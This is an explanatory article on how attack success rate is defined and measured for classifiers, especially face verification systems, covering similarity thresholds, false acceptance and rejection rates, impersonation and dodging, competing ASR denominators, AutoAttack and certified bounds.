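# Attack success rate as a measure of classifier robustness, and its dependence on the decision threshold

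## Similarity scores, thresholds and error rates in face verification

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wants. Researchers use it to measure how well a classifier, a program that assigns inputs to categories, withstands deliberate changes to its inputs. They often apply it to face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A verification system computes a similarity score for the two photographs and accepts them as showing the same person if the score reaches the operating threshold. The system's operator chooses this threshold, and the measured success rate of an attack changes with it.

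*3D-Aware Adversarial Makeup Generation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2023) proposed a defence against unwanted face recognition that digitally adds makeup to a person's photograph so that software identifies them as somebody else. The paper tested IRSE50, a publicly available recognition model, at two similarity thresholds, 0.241 and 0.313. An altered photograph that scored 0.27 against a picture of the target person would pass at the first threshold and fail at the second. The choice of threshold can greatly change the success rate over a whole test set. When the paper's method altered 334 faces from the LADN dataset, another model, FaceNet, accepted 72.98% of the results as the target person at its lenient threshold and 26.07% at its strict one.

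### Picking a class and comparing two faces

An ordinary image classifier has a fixed list of classes. It scores each class and returns the one with the highest score, so nobody has to choose a cut-off. An attack succeeds when a wrong class scores highest.

A face network can work this way if its developers know in advance whose faces it will be given. In *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019) trained a new final layer for a face network so that it sorted photographs among 500 people. A phone or a border gate, however, has to handle faces that were not in the training data. According to *AdvFaces* (Deb, Zhang and Jain, 2019), face recognition systems do without the class-picking layer because the number of identities is not fixed. The systems use the numbers that the network computes just before that layer.

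Verification then runs in steps. Software finds the face, locates five landmarks on it, rotates and scales the picture so that the landmarks fall in standard positions, and crops it. According to Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, this is what deployed systems do, although many published attack evaluations skip the alignment. The network turns the crop into a feature vector, a list of numbers that training has made similar for photographs of one person and dissimilar for photographs of different people. If f(a) and f(b) are the vectors for photographs a and b, the similarity score is usually the cosine of the angle between them:

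s(a, b) = f(a) · f(b) / (‖f(a)‖ ‖f(b)‖)

The score s(a, b) ranges from −1 to 1. The system accepts the pair when s(a, b) ≥ τ, where τ is the operating threshold, and rejects it otherwise. Commercial products follow the same rule but use their own scales. Microsoft's *Characteristics, limitations, and best practices for improving accuracy* describes a service whose score and threshold both lie between 0 and 1. The service reports a match when the score is at or above the threshold, which the customer can change.

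Some papers give distances instead of similarities. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of attacks on face recognition, accepts a pair when the squared distance between the two vectors is below a threshold. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2s, where s is the cosine similarity, so the two measures give the same decisions at corresponding thresholds. The benchmark's threshold of 1.432 for ArcFace, a widely used model, corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.284.

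An image that fools a classifier may not fool a verifier, because a face can be classified as the wrong person and still have a low similarity score with that person's photographs. Massoli and colleagues tested this with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which they consider one of the strongest against classifiers. They set a cosine similarity threshold of 0.448 and measured the share of pairs of different people that reached it before and after the attack. When the attacker accepted any wrong class, the share rose only from 8.0% to 9.3%. When the attacker targeted a particular person, it fell from 50.5% to 34.9%, but this fall is hard to interpret because the starting share is oddly high for photographs of different people.

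### False acceptance and false rejection

Two photographs of the same person form a genuine pair, and two photographs of different people form an impostor pair. The words come from the testing of access systems, where Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, call a user's truthful claim to an identity genuine and a false one an impostor claim. A verifier can make one mistake on each kind of pair:

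- The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of unattacked impostor pairs that the system accepts, that is, the share with s ≥ τ.
- The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of genuine pairs that it rejects, the share with s < τ.

Strictly, a false match rate is calculated per comparison, while a false acceptance rate is calculated per transaction, in which the user may have several tries. ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021) lists the first under comparison performance and the second under the performance of the verification system. If a system allowed three tries, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a false match, its false acceptance rate would be close to three in a thousand. Papers on attacks mostly score one comparison at a time and call the result by either name.

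The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" have long caused confusion. Mansfield and Wayman found that writers on large identification databases used "false rejection" for what writers on access control called a "false acceptance", a match between a newcomer's sample and somebody else's record. In a benefits office that enrols each person once, such a match leads to a refusal. Mansfield and Wayman resolved the conflict by making "acceptance" always refer to the user's claim. In verification the claim is "I am this person", so the confusion does not arise.

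A FAR of 0.001 means that the system accepts one in a thousand unattacked impostor comparisons. The share of acceptances that are wrong is a different quantity, because it also depends on how many impostors turn up. If 10,000 people present themselves truthfully and 100 under a false identity, a system with a FAR of 0.001 and an FRR of 0.01 will admit about 9,900 truthful users and, on average, 0.1 impostors.

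### Choosing a point on the curve

Raising the threshold never increases the FAR and never decreases the FRR. Testers therefore compute both rates at every threshold and plot one against the other as a detection error trade-off curve. Many papers present the same information as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of genuine pairs that the system accepts, 1 − FRR, against the FAR. An operating threshold corresponds to one point on either curve.

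At one threshold the two error rates are equal, and their common value is called the equal error rate. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) lists it among the standard measures. It summarises a model in a single number, but few people would use that threshold to control a locked door. Massoli and colleagues took their threshold of 0.448 from the equal error rate, though they noted that in access control a false acceptance is a greater threat than a false rejection, and that testers should examine the curve down to very low FARs. In one of their samples, 4.0% of impostor pairs reached the threshold before any attack, forty times as many as a FAR of 0.001 would allow, so their attack results are for a lenient system.

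Evaluators usually fix the FAR first and then find the threshold that produces it on a set of impostor pairs. This threshold differs between models because each network spreads its vectors out differently. The table gives the cosine thresholds that *3D-Aware Adversarial Makeup Generation for Facial Privacy Protection* used for four models, and shows whether each model would accept a pair that scores 0.27.

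| Model | Threshold for FAR 0.01 | Threshold for FAR 0.001 | A pair scoring 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.228 | passes both |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.313 | passes only the first |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.381 | fails both |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.591 | fails both |

A raw score of 0.27 is thus a fairly confident match for one model and a clear rejection for another. An attack that raises the score to 0.27 cannot be judged a success or a failure without knowing the model and its threshold.

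High-security settings require a FAR well below 0.001. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, note that the US standards agency NIST reports verification performance at a false match rate of one in a million, and they estimate that four open-source models need cosine thresholds between about 0.52 and 0.55 to reach it. Commercial services often let the customer choose the threshold. One supplier's manual, *Access Documentation*, describes a single confidence score returned with reference thresholds for risks of one in a thousand, one in ten thousand (the default) and one in a hundred thousand. Amazon's face comparison service returns a confidence score from 0 to 100 and has a default threshold of 80, but Amazon recommends 99 or higher for law enforcement. The company does not publish the formula behind the score, so a customer cannot work out from the threshold alone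 how many strangers will be accepted.

### Adversarial examples, impersonation and dodging

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer, usually with changes that a person would either not notice or not find suspicious. In an impersonation attack on face verification, the attacker wants the system to accept the altered photograph as another person, and succeeds when the score is at or above the threshold. In dodging, which some papers call obfuscation or evasion, the attacker wants the system not to match the photograph to the person it shows, and succeeds when the score is below the threshold. Someone dodging a match may be a fugitive avoiding a watchlist, or a person who posts holiday pictures and does not want a search engine to index their face.

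Dodging succeeds below the threshold and impersonation above it, so moving the threshold makes one easier and the other harder. Parlayıcı and colleagues point out that testing with too low a threshold makes dodging look harder than it is and impersonation look easier. An operator who raises the threshold to lower the FAR and keep impostors out also makes dodging easier. The success rate for one attack is also a poor guide to the success rate for the other. Deb and colleagues tested their method against ArcFace at a threshold of 0.28, which gave a FAR of 0.001 on their data, and it succeeded in 64.53% of comparisons for dodging and 24.30% for impersonation.

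Experiments usually limit how much the attacker may change the image. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the attack must satisfy ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε is often called the perturbation budget. The meaning of ε depends on the norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε limits the largest change to any single pixel value. Under the ℓ2 norm, it limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows large changes in a few places if the rest of the image stays nearly the same.

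The perturbation budget can matter as much as the threshold. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran a standard dodging attack on 300 portraits under the ℓ∞ norm, with pixel values from 0 to 255. When they fed whole photographs to the recognition models, as most published evaluations do, the attack succeeded 3.2% of the time with a budget of 8, 59.6% with 16 and 96.3% with 32. But when Massoli and colleagues doubled the budget for one of their attacks from 5 to 10, impersonation success rose only from 92.8% to 93.6%. A per-pixel budget does not suit makeup attacks well, since lipstick changes some pixels a great deal, and papers on these attacks tend to report measures of image quality instead.

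Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture, its parameters and the gradients that show how each pixel affects the score. A black-box attacker has none of these. Black-box attackers often prepare the image on a substitute model, hoping that the effect carries over to the real one, which researchers call transfer. They may also submit photographs to the real system and learn from the scores it returns. Deb and colleagues describe an intermediate case they call semi-white-box, in which the attacker trains an image generator with full access to one model and then uses it against others without any access to them.

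White-box access generally makes an attack easier, but not always. At thresholds set for a false match rate of one in a million, Kim and colleagues succeeded 76.83% of the time against the model they had access to, and between 32.63% and 89.27% of the time against three others that they treated as unknown. They attribute the higher figures to how those models distribute faces in their feature space.

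### Why a false acceptance rate does not describe attackers

Testers estimate a FAR by scoring many pairs of photographs of different people who have made no effort to resemble one another. A FAR of 0.001 means that one in a thousand such pairs reaches the threshold. An attacker who adjusts an image to raise its score does not produce a random pair of this kind, so the FAR does not give the attacker's chance of success. In their 2002 guide to measuring error rates, Mansfield and Wayman left out vulnerability and security testing, which they described as separate kinds of test and "possibly more important".

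In the experiment by Massoli and colleagues, 4.0% of impostor pairs reached the threshold of 0.448 before the attack, and 92.8% reached it after an attack that worked directly on the feature vectors and changed each pixel by at most 5. The threshold and the system's false acceptance rate were the same throughout.

A strict threshold does not prevent impersonation by itself. Kim and colleagues tested two attacks on Amazon's service, using faces from the public dataset Labeled Faces in the Wild. An earlier attack, which they repeated, succeeded in 21.13% of attempts at the default threshold of 80 and 0.33% at the recommended threshold of 99. Their own attack succeeded in 92.80% of attempts at 99.

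## What attack success rate and accuracy under attack each count

An attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of attempted attacks that succeed. Papers differ in which attempts they include and in what the classifier must do for an attempt to count as a success, so two papers can report different rates for the same attack on the same model.

### The four formulas

Suppose a tester has N inputs. For each input xᵢ, the correct answer is yᵢ, the classifier C answers C(xᵢ), and the attacker's altered version is xᵢ′. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, so summing it over the inputs counts those for which the statement is true.

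| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | (1/N) Σ 1{C(xᵢ′) = yᵢ} |
| ASR over all inputs | (1/N) Σ 1{C(xᵢ′) ≠ yᵢ} |
| ASR over initially correct inputs | (1/M) Σ 1{C(xᵢ) = yᵢ and C(xᵢ′) ≠ yᵢ} |
| Targeted ASR | (1/N) Σ 1{C(xᵢ′) = tᵢ} |

Here M is the number of inputs the classifier classifies correctly before the attack, and tᵢ is the wrong answer the attacker wants for input i.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tested 15 attacks on 16 image classifiers. It used accuracy under attack, the ASR over initially correct inputs for untargeted attacks (those that aim for any wrong answer), and the targeted ASR. The face recognition benchmark by Yang and colleagues uses the ASR over all inputs. Each input is a pair of photographs, one of which the attacker alters. The correct answer is 1 for a genuine pair and 0 for an impostor pair.

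Every attacked input gets either a right answer or a wrong one, so for an untargeted attack counted over all inputs:

ASR = 1 − accuracy under attack

For a targeted attack, attack success rate does not equal one minus accuracy under attack, because the classifier can be wrong without giving the answer the attacker wanted. Suppose it gets 20% of the attacked inputs right, gives the target answer for 30%, and gives some other wrong answer for the remaining 50%. The targeted attack success rate is then 30%, while one minus accuracy under attack is 80%.

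For the ASR over initially correct inputs, the relation also involves clean accuracy. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, attack only the inputs that a classifier gets right and count the others as wrong throughout. A fraction 1 − ASR of the initially correct inputs survives the attack, which gives:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR)

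Rearranging this gives ASR = 1 − (accuracy under attack / clean accuracy). This equals 1 − accuracy under attack only if the classifier makes no mistakes before the attack or gets nothing right after it. The relation also assumes that inputs misclassified before the attack stay misclassified. If a tester attacks every input, some alterations may correct a mistake, and accuracy under attack then exceeds the product by the share of inputs corrected.

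*TextDecepter* (2020), which describes an attack on text classifiers, gives another definition. It measures accuracy on 1,000 test samples before and after the attack and calls the difference the attack success rate. This rate can never exceed the clean accuracy, so if a model has 70% clean accuracy, an attack that turns every correct answer into a wrong one has a success rate of 70%.

### The choice of denominator

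Two hypothetical models classify the same 1,000 test inputs. Without an attack, model A gets 950 right and model B gets 700 right. Under an untargeted attack, each model still gets 380 right, all of which it also got right without the attack.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 950 | 700 |
| Right under attack | 380 | 380 |
| Right answers lost to the attack | 570 | 320 |
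| ASR over all inputs | 62% | 62% |
| ASR over initially correct inputs | 60% | 45.7% |
| Clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack | 57 points | 32 points |

The ASR over all inputs is the same for both models because it includes their ordinary mistakes. Model B misclassified 300 inputs before the attack, and the formula counts each one as a successful attack. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on the audio input of models that also take video and text, leaves out such inputs so that the models' existing errors do not inflate the rate.

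The inflation can be large. Dong and colleagues measured clean accuracies from 66.3% to 94.1% for their classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, one model had a clean accuracy of 49.0%. An attack that did nothing would have a success rate of 51.0% against that model if the rate were calculated over all inputs.

Counting only initially correct inputs can make a worse model look more robust. Models A and B give the same number of right answers under attack, and A gives 250 more when there is no attack, yet B has the lower ASR, 45.7% against 60%. A model that gets difficult inputs wrong from the start can have a lower ASR because only the easier ones are left to attack. The two rates also describe different sets of inputs, 950 for A and 700 for B. To compare the models on the same inputs, a tester can attack only those that both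 get right.

Neither rate is much use without the clean accuracy, and a paper that gives both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack lets the reader calculate either rate. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the RobustBench leaderboard records each model's clean accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

The choice of denominator matters less when a model makes few mistakes. Under the convention of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, the ASR over all inputs exceeds the ASR over initially correct inputs by:

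accuracy under attack × (1 − clean accuracy) / clean accuracy

Accuracy under attack cannot be higher than clean accuracy here, so the gap is never larger than the clean error rate. The 15 ordinarily trained face models in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues had clean accuracies between 98.2% and 99.7% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, so the two rates could differ by at most 1.8 percentage points over the whole test set.

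Papers on face verification usually report dodging and impersonation separately, so each has its own clean error rate. For impersonation this is the false acceptance rate, which hardly affects the result at a value of 0.001. For dodging it is the false rejection rate, which may be much larger. If a system rejects 10% of genuine pairs without any attack, a dodging rate counted over all genuine pairs starts at 10%.

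### Wrong answers, changed answers and target answers

An attack can make the classifier's answer wrong, change it, or make it the one the attacker wants. These outcomes often occur together, and papers sometimes use one name for more than one of them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that many papers require the original input to be classified correctly, while some accept any altered input that is classified differently from the original.

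Papers define "fooling rate" differently. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) looked for a single alteration that would work on most photographs, and reported the share of 50,000 ImageNet images whose predicted label changed when the researchers added it. This "fooling ratio" includes images that went from one wrong label to another, or from a wrong label to the right one. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on target recognition in radar images, uses "fooling rate" and "attack success rate" interchangeably, but its formula counts only initially correct images that become wrong. It then averages the rates across classes, so a class with few images counts as much as a class with many.

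The three counts can differ widely for Model B. Suppose the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer for each of the 1,000 inputs, and the attack turned 320 right answers into wrong ones. Of the 300 inputs that were already wrong, 240 moved to a different wrong answer and 60 kept the old one. The answer is now wrong for 620 inputs and has changed for 560. If 150 of the wrong answers are the ones the attacker wanted, the attack success rate is 62%, 56% or 15%, depending on which count is used.

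Some of those 150 may have been classified as the target before the attack, and the targeted formula counts them too. Dong and colleagues picked each target at random from all the classes except the true one. With ten classes, nine are wrong for any image, so an initially misclassified image has a one in nine chance of already being classified as its target. The expected targeted ASR before any attack is therefore about 3.7% for their CIFAR-10 model with 66.3% clean accuracy, and about 0.8% for their ordinarily trained model, with 92.6% clean accuracy.

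The appropriate count depends on the attacker's goal. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, even though flagging a harmless program as malware is also an error.

A face verification system gives one of two answers, match or non-match, so a wrong answer is always the one the impersonator or dodger wants. A changed answer, however, can be correct, because the system may have been wrong about the pair before the attack. A tester who counted changed answers would therefore score an attack as successful even if it made the system reject an impostor it had previously accepted.

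There is also the question of what "wrong" refers to. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three definitions of a successful alteration, according to what the new answer C(x′) differs from:

- Under "prediction change", it differs from the classifier's answer to the original input.
- Under "corrupted instance", it differs from the correct answer to the original input.
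- Under "error region", it differs from the correct answer to the altered input.

The last two definitions give different answers when the alteration changes what the input shows. If somebody edits a portrait until it is a faithful likeness of another person, a system that matches it to that person has made an error under the corrupted-instance definition but not under the error-region definition. Diochnos and colleagues favour the error-region definition because it guarantees that the classifier is wrong about the input it receives. In a simple learning problem with strings of zeros and ones, they found that the definitions sometimes led to significantly different results.

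The error-region definition is hard to apply to photographs because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, testers usually have no labels for the altered inputs. They use the original image's label instead. This is the corrupted-instance definition, which accuracy under attack is based on. The three definitions agree if the classifier is right about the original and the alteration is too small to change the correct answer. A small perturbation budget makes the second condition plausible but does not ensure the first.

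### Fragility and robustness

*FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a framework for testing face recognition, defines attack success rate as one minus accuracy under attack and states that a higher value means a more fragile system. In one of its tests, the attacker knew a model's architecture but not its training data and placed patterned stickers on the faces. The success rate was 0.92, so the model still identified 8% of the people.

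Their formula suits dodging, where any wrong answer is a success, but taken literally it can overcount successful impersonations, where the model must name a specific person. Some of the models that Tong and colleagues tested choose among 100 known people. For these models, the formula would count an impersonation as a success even if the model named one of the 98 people who are neither the attacker nor the target.

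Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, use a measure that runs in the other direction. Their test suite, RobFace, is a fixed collection of altered face pairs. Each test case consists of an original pair x, an altered pair x′ and a label y, and the robustness of a system h is:

robustness = 1 − P(h(x′) ≠ y)

where P is the share of cases in the suite for which the statement holds. This is accuracy under attack on a prepared set of attacks, so a higher value is better. Zhang and Sun also describe the score in words as the share of cases in which the system gives the same answer to x and x′. The two versions differ if the system is wrong about the original pair. A system that wrongly rejects a genuine pair both before and after the alteration has kept its answer, but the formula counts it as an error.

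The score is meant to approximate worst-case robustness, which Zhang and Sun define as:

P(there is no x′ with d(x, x′) < ε and h(x′) ≠ y)

Here P is the probability over pairs drawn from the population of interest, d measures the size of the alteration and ε is the perturbation budget. An input passes only if every permitted alteration leaves the answer correct. Making no change counts as a permitted alteration, so an input the system gets wrong without an attack also fails. Worst-case robustness is therefore accuracy under a perfect attack, counted over all inputs.

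Testers can't try every alteration, so they normally run an attack that searches for a harmful one. The search can miss a harmful alteration that exists, so accuracy under a real attack is always at least as high as accuracy under a perfect attack on the same inputs. The search is also slow, because it must query the system at every step for every input.

RobFace avoids this by doing the search in advance on other systems. For one set of images, Zhang and Sun took 6,000 face pairs and added synthetic glasses that covered at most 5% of the image. They adjusted the glasses step by step against one face network, keeping a new version only if it shifted the network's output further than earlier versions. This produced about 600,000 candidates. A search algorithm then selected 2,334 of them so that five known systems' scores on the selection would follow their accuracy under projected gradient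 descent (PGD), a standard white-box attack. Zhang and Sun prepared similar sets for seven other kinds of alteration, including face masks, lighting changes and small pixel changes.

Zhang and Sun compared the suite with PGD on nine face recognition systems. The correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.90 for glasses to 0.99 for several other alterations, although these figures include the five systems used to select the cases. The suite took between 14 and 167 seconds on average, depending on the system, while PGD took between 19 minutes and almost four hours. When they prepared the glasses cases by random sampling instead of step-by-step search, the correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.19.

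A high correlation means that the suite ranks systems in much the same way as PGD does, but the scores themselves can still differ, as they visibly did for changes of lighting. The suite was also selected to distinguish between systems, so a score of 0.6 does not mean that a system would withstand attacks on 60% of the pairs it meets in use.

A developer could also train a system on the published test cases. Zhang and Sun tried this with one system, and its score for glasses rose from 0 to 0.98. When they selected a new set of cases with a different random seed, the score dropped to 0.52. They attribute the remaining improvement to the training having made the system more robust to altered faces in general.

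## Why one minus accuracy under attack is a convenient measure, and what it assumes

The success rate of an untargeted attack, counted over all inputs, is the classifier's error rate on attacked inputs, or one minus its accuracy under attack. It is easy to calculate and lets testers compare very different systems. However, it describes robustness well only if the attack is close to the strongest possible, the classifier makes few mistakes without an attack, all mistakes are about equally serious, and the rule that turns scores into answers is fixed.

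### What makes the measure convenient

A tester can calculate error under attack from the classifier's answers on the altered inputs and the test set's correct labels. The result is on the same scale as ordinary test error. If a classifier gets 6% of inputs wrong without an attack and 25% wrong with one, the attack raises its error rate by 19 percentage points.

Calculating one minus accuracy under attack requires only predicted labels from the classifier, so it works for any classifier and any attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, applied it to models that classify handwritten digits and to models that sort photographs into a thousand classes. All but one of their attacks used the models' gradients.

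The sampling error is simple too, because each input is either right or wrong. If e is the error under attack on N independently drawn inputs, then:

standard error = √(e(1 − e) / N)

For an error of 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3 percentage points on either side with 1,000 inputs and about 1 point with 10,000. These intervals tend to be too narrow for pairs of faces that reuse the same photographs, because such pairs are not independent.

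Testers can compare two attacks more precisely by running both on the same inputs. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which studies attacks that change only a few pixels, does this with McNemar's test. The test considers only the inputs on which exactly one attack succeeds, and checks whether one attack succeeds on more of them than chance would explain.

Error under attack also gives a natural way to combine attacks: an input counts as lost if any of them succeeds. If xᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾ is the version of input i that attack a produces, the combined error is:

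(1/N) Σ maxₐ 1{C(xᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾) ≠ yᵢ}

When several attacks are combined, an input counts as an error if the model misclassifies it under any of them. The combined error is at least as high as the error under any single attack, and often higher, because different attacks succeed on different inputs. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks in this way. Against one model trained on CIFAR-10, the four attacks separately produced errors of 40.91%, 66.39%, 68.81% and 35.78%, and the combined error was 70.65%.

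Carlini and colleagues recommend this input-by-input count because it avoids inconclusive results in which two defences each do better against a different attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) also includes the unaltered image among the versions it tries, so inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack count as failures.

### Lower and upper bounds on worst-case error

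Random testing is a poor way to estimate worst-case error (the error under a perfect attack) because it can easily miss rare failures, which an attack searches for directly. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

Each success proves that the classifier can fail on that input, so error under attack is a lower bound on worst-case error. An upper bound requires a formal certificate, a mathematical proof that no permitted alteration of a given input produces a wrong answer. Together they give:

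error under attack ≤ worst-case error ≤ 1 − share of inputs certified

The two bounds can be close. Croce and Hein attacked a handwritten-digit classifier that its developers had trained to be certifiable. Its accuracy under attack was 93.96%, and its developers had certified an accuracy of at least 93.32%. The worst-case error on those test images was therefore between 6.04% and 6.68%.

Such a narrow range is unusual. Proofs are hard to compute for large networks, and verification programs sometimes return "unknown". The tester then has to count the input as uncertified, which raises the upper bound even if the classifier is robust. As Carlini and colleagues note, a certificate also covers only the inputs tested. Sampling error still applies when a tester generalises to other inputs.

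The upper bound also depends on the verification program being correct. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tested such programs on 26 networks deliberately trained to contain 206 known failures that ordinary attacks would be unlikely to find. It exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers (α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a version of the benchmark. Checking an attack's success is much easier because the tester only has to measure the size of the alteration and run the classifier on the altered image.

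### The strength of the attack

Without a certificate of robustness, a low error under attack is hard to interpret. The attack may have failed because the classifier is robust or because the search for adversarial examples was poor.

Croce and Hein found one common reason for a poor search. Many attacks follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which rises as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct class. If the classifier gives the correct class a probability of almost exactly 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. An attack of this kind reduced one CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. The standard attack PGD became far more effective when Croce and Hein divided all of the model's class scores by a constant, which does not change any answer because the highest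 score stays highest.

AutoAttack is designed to avoid such failures without tuning for each model. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest alteration that changes the classifier's answer, and the fourth searches at random without gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic defences. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 defences and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining defence, the original paper had run PGD from 180 starting points and reported an accuracy 0.03 points below the AutoAttack result.

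The corrections also changed the order of the defences. One CIFAR-10 defence had a reported accuracy under attack of 68.7%, compared with 47.04% for an older model. AutoAttack reduced the newer defence's accuracy to 36.45% and the older one's to 44.04%. A weak attack can overstate the robustness of some models more than others, so comparisons between models can also be wrong.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) found a smaller reversal when it tested published defences on 1,000 ImageNet images. Under PGD with 100 steps, Chen2024 WRN-50-2 kept 48.4% accuracy and XCiT-S12 kept 46.0%. Under AutoAttack, the figures were 42.4% and 43.1%. The AutoAttack difference is only seven images, so it does not establish that XCiT-S12 is more robust, but Chen2024 WRN-50-2 no longer leads.

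Defenders reply that a varied set of attacks makes large overestimates unlikely. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) makes this argument for its own results, noting that one of AutoAttack's components does not use gradients. This is a good answer to the problem of vanishing gradients but a weaker one to Carlini and colleagues, who argue that testers should design attacks for each defence because existing attacks were developed against earlier ones. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

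RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for these defences, combines the two approaches. Besides its standard AutoAttack test, it accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model, so that it can show the lowest accuracy anyone has found. Its maintainers argue that custom attacks take a lot of time and cannot be standardised. They think the standard test is accurate in most cases, as long as the leaderboard restricts the kinds of model it admits.

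The leaderboard is still a common reference, but when *VanillaBench* examined its 186 models in July 2026, the newest dated from 2024. Attacks have continued to improve. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built new combinations of attacks and tested them on 13 defences. Under the ℓ∞ norm, their combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of the 13 when judged over a range of perturbation budgets. Under the ℓ2 norm, they did so on 12 with a limit of 4,000 queries per input, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. For attacks that change only a few pixels, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that its single new attack was significantly stronger than an older combination in eight settings and matched it in nine.

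Scionis and colleagues object that AutoAttack does not show how far its result is from the worst case. They instead measure how far an attack's result is from the best result in a large pool of attacks. This can reveal that a particular attack is weak, but all the attacks in the pool may miss the same failures. Accuracy under attack is therefore best read as the lowest figure found so far, and reports should include the name of the attack and the date of the test.

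### Clean errors within the total

If testers count inputs misclassified before the attack as wrong throughout, as RobustBench does, error under attack splits into two parts:

1 − accuracy under attack = (1 − clean accuracy) + (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack)

One minus accuracy under attack is the clean error plus the share of inputs on which the attack turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The table shows this split for the model with the highest accuracy under attack on each of three RobustBench leaderboards, using the accuracies that *VanillaBench* lists. CIFAR-100 contains small images like those in CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The perturbation budgets are for pixel values between 0 and 1.

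| Test set and ℓ∞ budget | Clean error | Correct answers overturned | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 6.40% | 18.32% | 24.72% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 24.87% | 30.35% | 55.22% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 21.20% | 16.68% | 37.88% |

More than half of the ImageNet model's error under attack comes from images it misclassifies even without the attack. The CIFAR-10 model has a much lower total error, but the attack changed slightly more of its answers from right to wrong. Ranking the two models by total error would therefore give the wrong order for the attack's effect. Neither ranking shows which training method is better, because the two tests use different images and attack budgets.

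A wrong answer does the same harm whether or not an attacker caused it, and a user who wants to know how often the system will be wrong under attack needs the total error rate. Separating the errors the attack caused from those the classifier makes anyway requires only one more number, the clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues recommend always reporting clean accuracy because a defence that lowers it may not be worth having if attacks are rare and the errors they cause do little harm.

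The leading CIFAR-10 defence shows how this trade-off works. *VanillaBench* gives its clean accuracy as 93.6% and that of the best ordinary model as 99.5%. If attacks always succeed against the ordinary model and a share q of inputs is attacked, the two models make the same number of errors when:

0.5(1 − q) + 100q = 6.4(1 − q) + 24.72q

The solution is q ≈ 0.073, so the defended model makes fewer mistakes only if attackers alter more than about 7% of the inputs. If we compared only error under attack, the defended model would always seem better.

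### One budget and the whole curve

Each measurement of error under attack applies to one perturbation budget. A larger budget allows every alteration that a smaller one does, so worst-case error cannot fall as the budget grows. Testers can show this by plotting attack success rate against the budget.

Let dᵢ be the size of the smallest alteration that makes the classifier wrong on input i, with dᵢ = 0 if it is already wrong. Then:

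ASR(ε) = share of inputs with dᵢ ≤ ε

If the smallest alterations that make a classifier get five inputs wrong are 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.10, the success rate is 20% at a budget of 0, 60% at 0.02 and 100% at 0.10. The curve of success rate against budget starts at the clean error, so it also shows how much of the total error is due to the attack.

Real attacks only estimate dᵢ, and the estimate is never too small. Some attacks search for the smallest successful alteration, so one run per input gives the entire curve. For attacks with a fixed budget, Dong and colleagues repeat the search with different budgets to find the smallest that succeeds on each input.

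Carlini and colleagues point out that if the measured success rate ever falls as the budget grows, the attack is faulty. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image into a plain grey square, so if a classifier still appears to do better than guessing at that budget, the attack has failed.

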